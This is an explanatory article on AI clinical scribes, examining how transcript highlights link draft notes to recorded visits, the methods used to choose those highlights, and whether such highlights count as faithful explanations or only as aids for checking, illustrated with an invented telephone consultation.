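# Transcript highlights as explanations of AI-generated clinical notes

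## How an AI scribe drafts a note and links it to the conversation

An AI scribe, also called an "ambient scribe" or "digital scribe", is software that records a clinical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note for a clinician to review and sign. The note is the lasting record of the patient's complaint, the findings, the diagnosis and the treatment, and other clinicians depend on it when they next see the patient. Writing it takes time, and *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) links interest in scribes to the paperwork that electronic records brought and to burnout among the clinicians who do it.

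Older dictation software needs the clinician to speak the note aloud, whereas an AI scribe works from the ordinary conversation between clinician and patient. AI scribes are already widely used. One maker, the American company Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

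The clinician has to check the scribe's unedited draft note before signing, but rereading the whole transcript would use up much of the time the scribe saved. Some products therefore let the clinician select part of the draft and see a marked passage of the conversation, called a transcript highlight, which the maker presents as the source of that part. At the least, the highlight shows the clinician where to check a statement. A clinician could also take it as an explanation of how or why the software wrote the statement, which is a much stronger claim.

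### From the recording to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a narrative review for clinicians, describes a chain in which each stage works only on the output of the previous one. First, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound, and the device measures the signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Anything the sound doesn't capture is not available to later stages, such as a gesture, a swollen ankle that the doctor sees but does not mention, or reasoning she keeps to herself.

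Speech recognition then turns the numbers into words. The recogniser picks a sequence of words that fits both the sound and the patterns of language in its training data, but several sequences may fit the same audio. In the service card for its scribe software, HealthScribe, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS (2025), gives the example of "The patient has high blood pressure" being transcribed as "The patent has a hyper tension". Clinical terms are especially prone to error. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public collection of 207 role-played visits with their notes, reports a transcript in which hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, became "high flow nephrosis". Makers try to reduce such errors with medical training data. Nabla, for instance, trained its own version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on 7,000 hours of medical visits that it had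 annotated by hand.

The software must also work out who is speaking. It groups the stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and gives each group a role, such as clinician or patient. A mistake here changes the meaning of the words even if they are transcribed correctly. In Kuhn's example, a clinician's question ends up in the record as the patient's own statement. HealthScribe assigns roles to as many as four speakers. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* sets the reliable limit for the company's scribe, Dragon Copilot, at two. The clinician is one speaker and everybody else is pooled as the other, so a daughter who answers for her father would share a label with him.

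A large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now drafts the note. Its input includes the transcript, a prompt (instructions about the output) and often a template that sets the headings and style. Facts can also come from outside the conversation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists extra context from the user and information from health records among the possible inputs. In Dragon Copilot, a clinician can begin a note before the visit and then record. Microsoft's *Review and transfer your note* explains that the software updates the earlier note from the transcript and may overwrite some or all of it. A correct sentence in a draft can therefore come from a record that nobody read aloud, so that no passage of the transcript is its source.

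NHS England also advises buyers to ask whether a product's summaries are extractive, taken directly from the transcript, or abstractive, combining information into new text. A simple text search could find the source of a copied sentence, but clinical notes condense the conversation and reword it. The conversations in ACI-BENCH average about 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the notes about 490, and Yim and colleagues point out that notes use medical jargon that never occurs in the conversation. One line of a note may draw on remarks several minutes apart and share hardly any words with them, so linking the two requires a judgement about meaning.

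In the last step, the clinician reviews the draft. NHS England tells health organisations to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it, and PYMNTS reports that Rhode Island law requires a review of the note. The clinician who signs the note is responsible for its content. Kuhn warns that fluent prose may discourage careful review, because a draft that reads as if a colleague had written it gives little sign of an error.

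A transcript highlight helps with this last step, but it links the note only to the transcript, not to the audio. If the speech recogniser transcribed a drug name incorrectly, the note and the highlighted passage will contain the same error. The clinician can catch it only by listening to the audio or remembering the conversation. HealthScribe returns a timestamp and a confidence score for every transcribed word, and an application can use the timestamps to find the matching part of the recording.

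### The sections of a note

Most notes follow some version of SOAP, which stands for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. In the AWS documentation for HealthScribe, the subjective part is what the patient reports about their health concerns, and the objective part is what the clinician observes through physical examination, laboratory work, imaging or other tests. The assessment is the clinician's evaluation of the patient's health, and the plan covers treatment, changes in habits and further appointments. There is no universal standard for the layout. Yim and colleagues split the objective part into one section for the day's physical examination and another for earlier test results. They also found that the same medical history could appear under its own heading in one note and within a general history in another.

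The sections of a note differ in how much of their content is spoken. Patients describe their symptoms aloud, but examination findings reach the transcript only if the clinician voices them, and many clinicians examine in silence. The assessment contains judgements that the clinician may never say aloud.

ACI-BENCH gives examples of details that would look normal in a real note but had no basis in the conversation. The people who prepared its notes, originally for marketing demonstrations, added these details for realism. Annotators with medical backgrounds later marked most of this text for removal. It included a normal neck examination, blood pressure readings, the statement that the patient understood and agreed with the plan, and reasons for treatment. One note recommended a shoulder scan "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear", though nobody had mentioned that purpose during the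 visit.

### An invented consultation

The following telephone consultation and draft note are invented. Lisinopril and losartan are both drugs for high blood pressure. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that often causes a dry cough, while losartan is from a different class that rarely does.

| Line | Speaker | Words in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Doctor | "Any allergies?" |
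| T2 | Patient | "Penicillin. It gave me a rash." |
| T3 | Doctor | "Still taking the lisinopril?" |
| T4 | Patient | "I stopped two weeks ago. The cough was awful." |
| T5 | Patient | "And I get dizzy when I stand up." |
| T6 | Doctor | "Let's try losartan, fifty, once a day." |
| T7 | Doctor | "I can't listen to your chest over the phone." |
| T8 | Doctor | "And no penicillin for you, I've got that." |

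| Line | Draft note |
|---|---|
| N1 | Allergy: penicillin (rash). |
| N2 | Stopped lisinopril two weeks ago because of cough. |
| N3 | Cough attributed to ACE inhibitor. |
| N4 | Start losartan 50 mg once daily. |
| N5 | Chest clear on auscultation. |

N1 has two possible sources. The patient names the allergy and mentions the rash in T2, and the doctor repeats only the allergy in T8.

N2 draws on both T3 and T4. The patient gives the timing and mentions the cough in T4, but the drug is named only in the doctor's question in T3. The words "because of" also add a causal link between two of the patient's remarks that the patient did not state.

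N3 is an inference. Nobody in the conversation mentions ACE inhibitors, and the doctor never says what caused the cough. A reader who knows the drug will find the line reasonable.

The one obvious place to check N4 is T6, which contains the drug, the number and the frequency. The doctor said only "fifty", and the scribe added the unit. T6 also contains no reason for the change of drug.

N5 is a fabrication, a statement with no basis in the conversation or in any record the scribe received. Auscultation means listening with a stethoscope, and the nearest passage, T7, rules it out.

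The draft leaves out the dizziness on standing that the patient mentioned in T5. This omission is clinically important because the doctor is about to prescribe a drug that lowers blood pressure.

### Linked Evidence and similar features

Abridge calls its highlighting feature Linked Evidence. According to its support page, the clinician opens the note in Abridge's web editor and selects any text she wants to verify, and the editor highlights the corresponding passage in a transcript panel. To hear the original recording, she double-clicks the passage or presses Play. Abridge's *Generative AI Platform for Clinical Conversations* also advertises the feature inside Hyperspace, the part of the Epic electronic record system where many hospital clinicians already work.

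In the invented case, a doctor who selects N1 would expect T2 to be highlighted, and could then play the patient's answer to check that the word was "penicillin". She cannot check the dizziness this way, because the draft has no text about it to select. A separate tool, Transcript Search, finds keywords anywhere in the conversation, but she would have to remember the complaint to search for it. The support page does not explain how the software chooses which passage to highlight.

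Other makers offer similar functions but differ in what they link. AWS sells HealthScribe to software companies, which build their own products on it. Each sentence in a HealthScribe summary comes with "evidence links", which identify the corresponding transcript segments, and the software company decides how to display these links. AWS describes the process in six steps and lists this "evidence mapping" last, after the summary is written.

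Heidi Health's *Heidi Verify* describes a check that runs on a drafted note only when the clinician requests it. The feature is in beta and open to some paying customers. It breaks the note into individual facts, such as a drug, a dose or a symptom, and compares each with the transcript and any other context the scribe had. The clinician can click through from a fact to its source text. An orange wavy underline marks possible problems, and an optional green highlight marks facts that passed the check. Heidi Health calls lines like N3 supported inferences, meaning reasonable clinical conclusions that nobody stated outright, and the check flags them without treating them as errors. The check is also designed to detect fabrications and omissions, unlike a highlight on selected text. The company warns that the analysis may not catch every issue and cannot detect a mishearing in the transcript.

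Dragon Copilot leaves more of the comparison to the clinician. Microsoft's *Review the transcript* describes a split view that shows the note and the transcript side by side. Another function, "Summarize evidence", gathers support for the note's diagnoses from both the transcript and the draft note itself. Evidence from the draft is a weak check because an error in the draft can then be used as evidence for itself. For nurses, who enter measurements in grids called flowsheets, Microsoft's *View your recording transcript (nursing)* describes a transcript view that shows the speech the values came from.

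Nabla's *Adding encounter quotes to your note* describes a feature that works in the opposite direction, in which the clinician marks a passage of the transcript and adds it to the note as a quotation. The origin of that text is certain because the clinician put it there herself.

### Three meanings of "this phrase informed the note"

Vendors make different claims about these links. Abridge makes a claim about origin, telling clinicians that they can see "exactly which part of the transcript it came from". AWS recommends its links for the more modest purpose of validating the summary, but its service card lists them under "Explainability", as a way to understand the context behind a statement. AWS also warns there that the links are "probabilistic insights generated by AI" and may be inaccurate. Given these differences, saying that a phrase informed the note could mean that the note's text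 came from the phrase, that the phrase can be used to check the text, or that it gives the text's context.

They may mean that the phrase supports the statement, so that the conversation bears the statement out. A reader can check this with only the transcript, the statement and enough medical knowledge to compare them, without knowing how the software works. T2 supports N1, and would do so even if a human secretary had typed the note. Many papers on summarisation call such a statement "faithful", which is unfortunate because the same word is also used for the next claim, which is quite different.

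A faithful highlight marks what the model relied on when it wrote the statement. Comparing the note with the transcript cannot establish this, because it depends on what happened inside the model's computation. Suppose that a highlight for N1 marks both sentences of T2, but the model took the word "penicillin" from T8 and only the rash from T2. The doctor would have no way of noticing the difference, because the highlight is still plausible, meaning that it looks to a reader like a good source, whether or not the model relied on it.

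A highlight can also be faithful to what the model relied on without being a source that a careful reader would accept. Suppose that the mention of the patient's chest in T7 led the model to write N5. A highlight on T7 would then be faithful, although T7 contradicts the statement. It would also be useful, since the doctor would see at once that no examination had taken place. Alternatively, the template may have had a heading for the chest, which the model filled with the usual normal finding. The model would then have relied on something outside the conversation, and a highlight anywhere in the transcript would misrepresent the statement's origin.

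The third claim is that the phrase gives the reason for the statement. A rationale is the reason a statement was included and worded as it was, which is different from the place where a reader can check it. A reader can check N4 against T6, but T6 does not explain why the draft uses the firmer "Start" when the doctor said "Let's try", why the model added a unit, or why it gave the new drug a line but not the dizziness. Those reasons may lie in the prompt, the template or habits the model acquired in training. The doctor's own reason for prescribing losartan is a separate fact about her thinking, which T4 suggests but she never stated.

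How much this matters depends on what the clinician wants to do. If she wants to confirm an allergy before signing, she only needs a line that supports it, so a plausible highlight that leads her to T2 is enough even if the model never used that line. If she finds N5 in her draft and wants to know whether the note from the next telephone visit will also report a clear chest, she needs to know what the model relied on and why it wrote N5.

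## How the highlighted phrases are chosen

An AI scribe can pick the source passage for a sentence before writing it, while writing it, or after the whole note is complete. A passage picked beforehand can shape the sentence, but a later search can only find a passage that fits what is already written. Published designs use five methods.

| Method | When the software picks the passage | What decides the pick |
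|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Before it fills the note | A model that recognises medical terms |
| Select first, then write | Before it writes each sentence | A separate selection step |
| Post-hoc link | After it has written the note | A comparison of the finished text with the transcript |
| Self-citation | While it writes | The source references that the writing model produces |
| Attention | While it writes | Numbers inside the writing model |

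### Extraction

Copying a note's words from the transcript is the surest way to know where they came from. *Method and system for generating transcripts of patient-healthcare provider conversations* (Strader, Ito and colleagues, 2020), a patent that Google filed in 2018, describes such a design. After speech recognition, a model trained to spot symptoms, drugs and other medical terms highlights them in the transcript. The software then puts the highlighted words under suitable headings in the note and links each to its place in the conversation. If a patient says that she felt feverish this morning, the software highlights "felt feverish" as a symptom and "this morning" as its onset.

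In the invented consultation, such a system would copy "penicillin" and "rash" from T2 into an allergy field. A perfect highlight would show exactly where the note's text came from, because the system would select the highlighted words first and then fill in the note from them. Pure copying could not produce a fabrication such as N5.

A link to the exact source words does not guarantee that the note preserves their meaning, however. One sample line in the patent is "No, no fevers or anything like that". A system that copied only "fevers" would record a symptom the patient had denied, and the link would still be accurate. The link also does not explain why the model chose those words. If the model left out the dizziness in T5, no highlight would explain why. A later Google patent, *Interface for patient-provider conversation and auto-generation of note or summary*, says users can click fragments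 of the note "to view how they were generated", but the click shows them only the source passage, not why the model selected it.

Even these early designs did more than copy the transcript. In one of the patent's screens, the note has "weight gain" where the doctor said "gained your weight". The software can also turn a list of terms into prose. In another screen, the doctor's highlighted remark about looking at a swelling prompts the software to display the patient's pulse and weight from the health record. A clinician who wanted to check those numbers would have to look in the record, because the remark only triggered their display.

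### Selecting first, then writing

Clinical notes are hard to assemble from phrases copied from the conversation. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) used 6,862 recorded visits from a collaboration with Abridge. About 24% of the words in the human-written notes, and 85% of the three-word sequences, did not occur in the conversation. The researchers therefore kept a selection step but used a language model to write the text.

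Their best design, Cluster2Sent, begins with a classifier that estimates whether each utterance is worth recording in each of 15 note sections. It learned this from notes in which trained annotators had marked the utterances that supported each sentence. A simple rule then groups selected utterances that are close together. Finally, a writing model takes one group and the section name and produces one sentence.

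For N2, the classifier would have to select T3 and T4 for the medications section. The two lines are adjacent, so the rule would group them, and the writing model would receive only those lines from the visit. The highlight is this group. If everything worked perfectly, it would contain all the words of the conversation that the writing model could have used, though the model may not have used all of them. The grouping rule can also cause errors. T2 and T8 both mention penicillin but are six lines apart, so the software might treat them as two groups and list the allergy twice.

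The limit applies only to the conversation, so the writing model can still draw on the section name and patterns it learned in training. For example, Krishna and colleagues gave two writing models a patient's remark about an old leg fracture. One model wrote under "immunizations" that the patient had had a flu shot, and the other wrote "xarelto", a blood thinner, under "medications". A highlight on the fracture remark would correctly show the only speech the models had received, but the remark supports neither statement.

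Models can also word a note differently even when the selected passage is relevant. In another example, the doctor calls amlodipine a good pill for high blood pressure, adds that the patient's pressure is now a bit low, and halves the dose. One model gave the chief complaint as "high blood pressure" and the other as "low blood pressure". Given a short exchange about the heart drug digoxin, a model wrote "history of heart disease", an inference much like N3.

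The design improved the notes. Trained annotators reviewed drafts for 45 conversations and counted the sentences that were correct, coherent and not repetitive. The share was 62% when a model wrote the whole note from the whole conversation, 69% when the same type of model worked from selected groups, and 75% with a stronger writing model. These models are now old, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the percentages.

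How much a highlight reveals about the writing step depends on whether the software really hides the rest of the source. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, used a similar order of work for summaries of several news articles and for long answers to questions. In the version that relies on prompts, Google's Gemini model first copies out the relevant spans. The software finds them in the documents by exact text matching and drops any it cannot find. The model then sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences in order. Formally, it chooses the next sentence to maximise

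$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i,\; C_{i+1})$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_i$ are the sentences it has already written and $C_{i+1}$ is the next group of spans.

The formula is stricter than the prompt, which gives the model the documents with the chosen spans marked, so the model can still see the surrounding text. Human judges found that the spans fully supported 80% of the summary sentences in the variant they assessed. Of the 109 sentences that fell short, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or the one next to it. The model had apparently used nearby text. In N2, the equivalent would be highlighting only T4 when the drug's name came from T3. A doctor checking the line would quickly find the name, but the highlight would be wrong because it left out text the model used.

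A detail can also leak from a sentence the model has already written into a later one whose highlight does not contain it. Slobodkin and colleagues give a good reason to accept this. They examined 113 sentences and found that about 30% of them were more cohesive when the model had access to the preceding text. Krishna and colleagues processed each group separately, and one of their notes said that a patient both denied and confirmed chest pain. One answer concerned the present and the other an earlier fall, but no step processed both.

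Scribe software from the company Corti makes the selection during the visit. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model reads the latest stretch of transcript and proposes short clinical statements called Facts. A second model checks each Fact against a set of criteria, and a third rewrites those that fail. The clinician can correct the Facts as they appear. After the visit, a language model writes the note from the Facts and a template, without using the transcript.

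A perfect link from such a note would therefore lead to a Fact. A transcript highlight would need a second link, from the Fact to the conversation, which Hansen and colleagues do not describe. A Fact is already a reworded statement, so if one read "stopped lisinopril because of cough", the causal claim in N2 would have been introduced before the note was written. The clinician may also add a Fact that nobody spoke aloud, and the resulting line in the note would rightly have no source in the transcript.

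### Post-hoc links

Software can also search the transcript for phrases to highlight after the note is written, without considering how the model produced each sentence. This post-hoc linking works with any model, including one that the scribe's maker rents from another company and cannot inspect.

The simplest search counts the words that the note and the transcript share. BM25, a common formula, gives rare words more weight, so "lisinopril" counts for more than "two". For N2, the search would find T4 through "stopped", "weeks" and "cough", and T3 through the drug's name. N3 shares only "cough" with the conversation, so the search would find T4 but nothing for "ACE inhibitor". For N5, it would find T7 because both contain "chest".

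Embeddings reduce the dependence on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so arranged that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a note sentence with embedding $u$ and a transcript sentence with embedding $v$, the software calculates the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and highlights transcript sentences that score above some cutoff. This can connect "dizzy when I stand up" with "orthostatic light-headedness", which share no words. But similarity of subject is not agreement, as N5 and T7 show.

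The best search method may depend on how freely the writing model rewords its source. Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, compared several methods on news summaries. Similarity-based methods performed well when the summaries stayed fairly close to the article. A method based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, performed well on heavily reworded summaries. Clinical notes contain both close and heavily reworded sentences, often side by side. Suhara and Alikaniotis define a source sentence as one that contains essential information in the summary, so a sentence can count as a source without evidence that the model used it.

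A language model can also do the matching. *LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes hospital discharge summaries from patient records. The system splits the finished summary and the records into sentences and gives every record sentence an identifier. For each summary sentence, OpenAI's GPT-4o then returns the identifiers of the record sentences that support it. When a doctor clicks on the summary, the software highlights those record sentences.

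In the main configuration, a smaller model that the researchers had adapted to medical records wrote the summary, not GPT-4o. GPT-4o receives the finished sentence and the records but has no access to the computation that connected them, so its choice of phrases can be plausible without being faithful. A perfect post-hoc link would show the clinician the passages that support a statement, or nothing when no support exists. For N5, it would correctly show nothing, which would warn her that the statement is unsupported. Software that always displays its nearest match cannot give this warning.

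LCDS combines methods, since it also contains a selection step. Before the system wrote any summaries, the researchers used BM25 to compare 500 earlier physician-written discharge summaries with the patients' records and find which record fields usually supply each part of a summary. The system draws on those fields for new patients. This selection limits what the writing model receives, but the highlight still comes from GPT-4o's later search.

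### Self-citation

In self-citation, the model that writes the text also cites its sources. Slobodkin and colleagues used one such method, ALCE, as a comparison. It prompts the model to insert the numbers of its source documents into the text as it writes. An AI scribe could cite numbered lines of the transcript in the same way, and each cited line could then be highlighted.

In self-citation, the model produces the citation as it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next, so nothing guarantees that the citation accurately reports what the model relied on. After writing N1, it may choose "T2" because that line fits the sentence, just as an outside reader would. If the model writes "T2" before the sentence instead, the sentence depends partly on that reference, which brings self-citation closer to selecting first.

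The model can also leave a citation out. When Slobodkin and colleagues used ALCE for long answers, 27% of the sentences had no citation, compared with none for their own method. A scribe's maker could have the software reject missing references, or references to lines that do not exist. The remaining references could still be wrong, and a model forced to cite something for N5 might choose T7.

### Attention

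*Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, a method that identifies sources as the model writes and requires no extra training. It uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes at each step of the computation. A language model has many layers, each layer has several units called attention heads, and every head produces its own weights. The raw weights vary so much between heads and between tokens that ClinTrace has to combine them in stages.

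The software first divides the transcript into sentences and records which sentence each token belongs to. For every token $t$ that the model writes, it then averages the weights on each transcript token $x$ over all $L$ layers and all $H$ heads in each layer. This step is called pooling:

$$\bar a_t(x)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_t^{(\ell,h)}(x)$$

Suppose a model had two layers with two heads each. If the weights from "cough" in N2 to "cough" in T4 were 0.40, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.02, the pooled weight would be 0.18.

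Next comes source assignment. The software takes the $k$ transcript tokens with the highest pooled weights, looks up their sentences, and gives the note token the label of the sentence that occurs most often:

$$\hat s(t)=\text{majority}\{\text{sentence}(x): x\in \text{top-}k(\bar a_t)\}$$

With $k=3$, the top tokens for "cough" might be "cough" and "awful" in T4 and "lisinopril" in T3, so T4 wins by two votes to one. Yan and colleagues found this vote far more reliable than using only the most heavily weighted token.

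The last step decides which sentences to show. For note sentence $j$, with the set of tokens $T_j$, the software calculates the share of tokens that carry each label $i$. It keeps every source whose share reaches a threshold, $\tau$:

$$A(j)=\left\{i:\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}\mathbf 1[\hat s(t)=i]\ \ge\ \tau\right\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 for a token with label $i$ and 0 for any other. To apply this to N2, treat each numbered line of the transcript as one sentence, and suppose the model divides N2 into ten tokens with these invented labels:

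| Tokens of N2 | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, two, weeks, ago, because, cough | T4 | 0.6 |
| lisin, opril, the full stop | T3 | 0.3 |
| of | T6 | 0.1 |

At $\tau=0.3$, the doctor sees T3 and T4, because T3 just reaches the threshold. At $\tau=0.4$, she sees only T4, which doesn't include the drug's name. The model's computation is the same in both cases. Neither setting alerts her that the word "because", which has the label T4, is unsupported.

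For one of their two models, Qwen2.5-VL, Yan and colleagues chose $k=3$ and $\tau=0.16$, which would show T3 and T4. They chose these values based on how well the resulting highlights agreed with reference labels from another language model, which marked the sentences it classed as supporting each statement. The tuning therefore favours supporting passages, even though the highlights are derived from a trace of the model's computation.

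The threshold also ignores importance. If a thirty-token sentence took only a two-token dose from T6, the share for T6 would be 0.07, and the line most worth checking would not be highlighted. Fabrications, on the other hand, can get highlights despite having no source in the transcript. Every token gets a transcript label, so at $\tau=0.16$ a sentence gets no highlight only if its tokens are spread over at least seven transcript sentences. N5 would almost certainly get one even if the normal chest finding came from the template, because the vote counts only transcript tokens.

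ClinTrace addresses this weakness with a groundedness score, $\phi$, which it calculates for each note sentence from the model's attention. The score tends to be higher when attention to the input is strong and lower when attention is divided among several passages. Software could send low-scoring sentences for review or withhold them. But strong attention doesn't always mean that the input supports the sentence. In one radiology example, the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored 0.034, while a correct sentence about an implanted catheter scored 0.035. Yan and colleagues attribute the heading's score to attention on the prompt, which had asked for that section.

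A highlight from this method would be faithful in the strict sense if attention perfectly recorded what the model drew on. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on attention weights matching the true evidence. Researchers dispute how closely they match, and a deletion test is a more direct check. Averaging can also hide evidence. *OmniTrace* (2026), which presents a related method and has the same first author, found that weighting the late layers equally missed evidence present in the model's attention. A trained version recovered that evidence but needed data from deletion experiments on the same model.

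### What scribe makers disclose

Only makers who can read their model's internal weights can use the attention method. Neither *OmniTrace* nor ClinTrace works with models that a company can reach only through a remote interface. Most of the ClinTrace researchers worked at Oracle Health AI, but they leave clinical deployment to future work and do not present the method as part of an Oracle product.

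Abridge, AWS and Heidi Health describe their highlights without naming the method that picks the passage. AWS and Heidi Health both link a finished note to the transcript, so their links are post-hoc in timing, but the software could be comparing words, comparing embeddings or using a language model. Abridge's support page does not give even the order of the steps. Krishna and colleagues used Abridge's data for a design that would yield highlights directly, but a research collaboration in 2020 is not evidence of how Linked Evidence works today. Google's patents show what the company wanted to protect, which may differ from anything it sold. Corti gives the fullest account of how its notes are generated, and that account includes no transcript highlight.

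A doctor who selects N2 in Abridge and sees T4 therefore cannot tell whether the model wrote N2 from T4 or a search found T4 afterwards.

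## Conceptual arguments: is a highlighted phrase a rationale?

Researchers disagree about whether it matters how the software found a highlighted passage. Some see a highlight as an aid for checking a sentence in the note, which works however the sentence was produced. Others hold that anything presented as an explanation must reflect how the output was produced. Critics of explainable AI, which tries to make models' outputs understandable to people, expect explanations of single outputs to give false assurance and would test the whole system instead.

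### Highlights as a checking aid

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built a tool for patients reading summaries of their own medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into claims and then matches each claim to a passage of the note, which the tool highlights when the reader points at the claim. These links are post hoc, and the researchers acknowledge that they need not match how the model generated the summary. They still expect the links to expose errors, because an unfounded claim will either have no highlight or lead to a related passage that may contradict it. In one example, the summary said that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure, and the link led to a line describing the patient's hypertension as stable.

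Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the general argument for this view. They argue that an explanation helps a person making a decision with AI advice only to the extent that it lets her verify the advice. If software reports that a maze has a way through, she must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the software also draws the path, she can quickly trace it, regardless of how the software found it. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision. They point out that people, too, often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that others can check the justification even though it does not describe how the answer was reached.

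To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. None of the tasks involved checking a clinical note.

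Whether a highlight allows verification also depends on the statement. Fok and Weld compare two cases. A reader can check where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But if a model wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader can't check the classification from the highlights, because they leave out the later lines that call the film terrible. N1 resembles the birthplace question, since T2 contains both the allergy and the reaction. N3 is closer to the film review, because T3 and T4 show that the patient took lisinopril and had a cough, but not that the drug caused the cough. The doctor has to judge that from what she knows about the drug and the patient.

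Confirming a statement from a highlight is also easier than rejecting it. In the maze, a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Likewise, if the doctor selects N2 and sees only T4, the missing drug name doesn't make the statement wrong, because the name is one line earlier. Even a passage that supports a statement is conclusive only if nothing else in the visit changes it. If the patient had said at the end of the call that the rash came from a different antibiotic, T2 would still match N1 word for word, and a highlight on T2 alone would seem to confirm an allergy that the patient had taken back. The doctor might remember the correction, but a colleague who relied on the highlight would miss it.

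### Highlights as claims about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the best-known statement of the stricter view in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on evaluating explanations of language-processing models. They consider it dangerous to confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

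A doctor with a draft note is in a better position than the judge because she can compare N1 with T2, while the judge cannot compare the prediction with a future that has not happened yet. Her check of the allergy is sound even if she is mistaken about where the model found the word "penicillin". With N3, however, she has the same problem as the judge. If T3 and T4 are highlighted, she may assume that the scribe compared the timing of the cough with that of the drug, when the model may only have produced a phrase that often appears in notes about lisinopril and coughs.

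Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the better-looking explanations would accompany the right answers, but the users would learn nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg object only to presenting such a checking aid as an account of how the model decided, so their objection applies to a transcript highlight only if somebody presents it that way.

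People who make these tools often make claims about where the text came from, sometimes without seeming to notice. Abridge tells clinicians that Linked Evidence lets them "verify the source" of text in the note, which is a claim about checking, but its next sentence is about where the text "came from". Kambhamettu and colleagues say in their abstract that the linked passages "informed" the summary, although their software matches the passages to the summary after it is written. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map, which shades the important parts of an input, as a claim about what influenced the model's output. By that standard, a highlight with a caption about origin needs evidence about the model, while one captioned "Check against this passage" needs evidence only that the passage is the right place to look.

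Asking readers whether a highlight looks right cannot provide that evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against assuming that a design is transparent without testing it, and this would apply to scribes that select passages before writing the note and to methods based on attention weights.

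Researchers have used several tests of faithfulness, each with its own assumption. One test assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This test is weak for clinical notes because a post-hoc search uses only the transcript and the finished note, so it gives identical highlights for any two models that write identical notes. The search would pass even if one model took "penicillin" from T2 and the other took it from T8. Deletion tests examine the model more directly, but Jacovi and Goldberg link them to an assumption they do not necessarily endorse, that each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption is hard to apply to N2, since "I stopped" in T4 has no clear meaning without the question in T3.

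Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. The maker of an AI scribe could report how faithful its highlights are for medication lines separately from assessments, where more of the text is inference.

### Testing the scribe instead of explaining the note

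Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued in a 2020 talk that explanations could lead doctors to rely too heavily on mistaken advice. She thought doctors needed to know when a model was likely to be wrong. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes work by Babic and colleagues, who call the false impression of understanding a model "ersatz understanding".

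These critics had in mind systems that advise on diagnosis and treatment, and only part of their case applies to notes. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise one of Ghassemi's reasons, that users often cannot decide whether an explanation of a single case is sensible and so fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If software highlights the part of a scan that contains a kidney, the viewer cannot know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. A blood glucose value, however, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it is a sensible basis for the output.

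The words in a transcript also have a clear meaning, but only to the reader. If T7 led the model to write N5, the model used the doctor's words very differently than any person would. A stronger reason to treat notes differently is that they have a source. A doctor who doubts a predicted diagnosis may have to order another test or wait, but if she doubts N1, she can read or play the patient's answer within seconds, without having to trust an explanation. The argument about false assurance is therefore much weaker for lines that report what somebody said.

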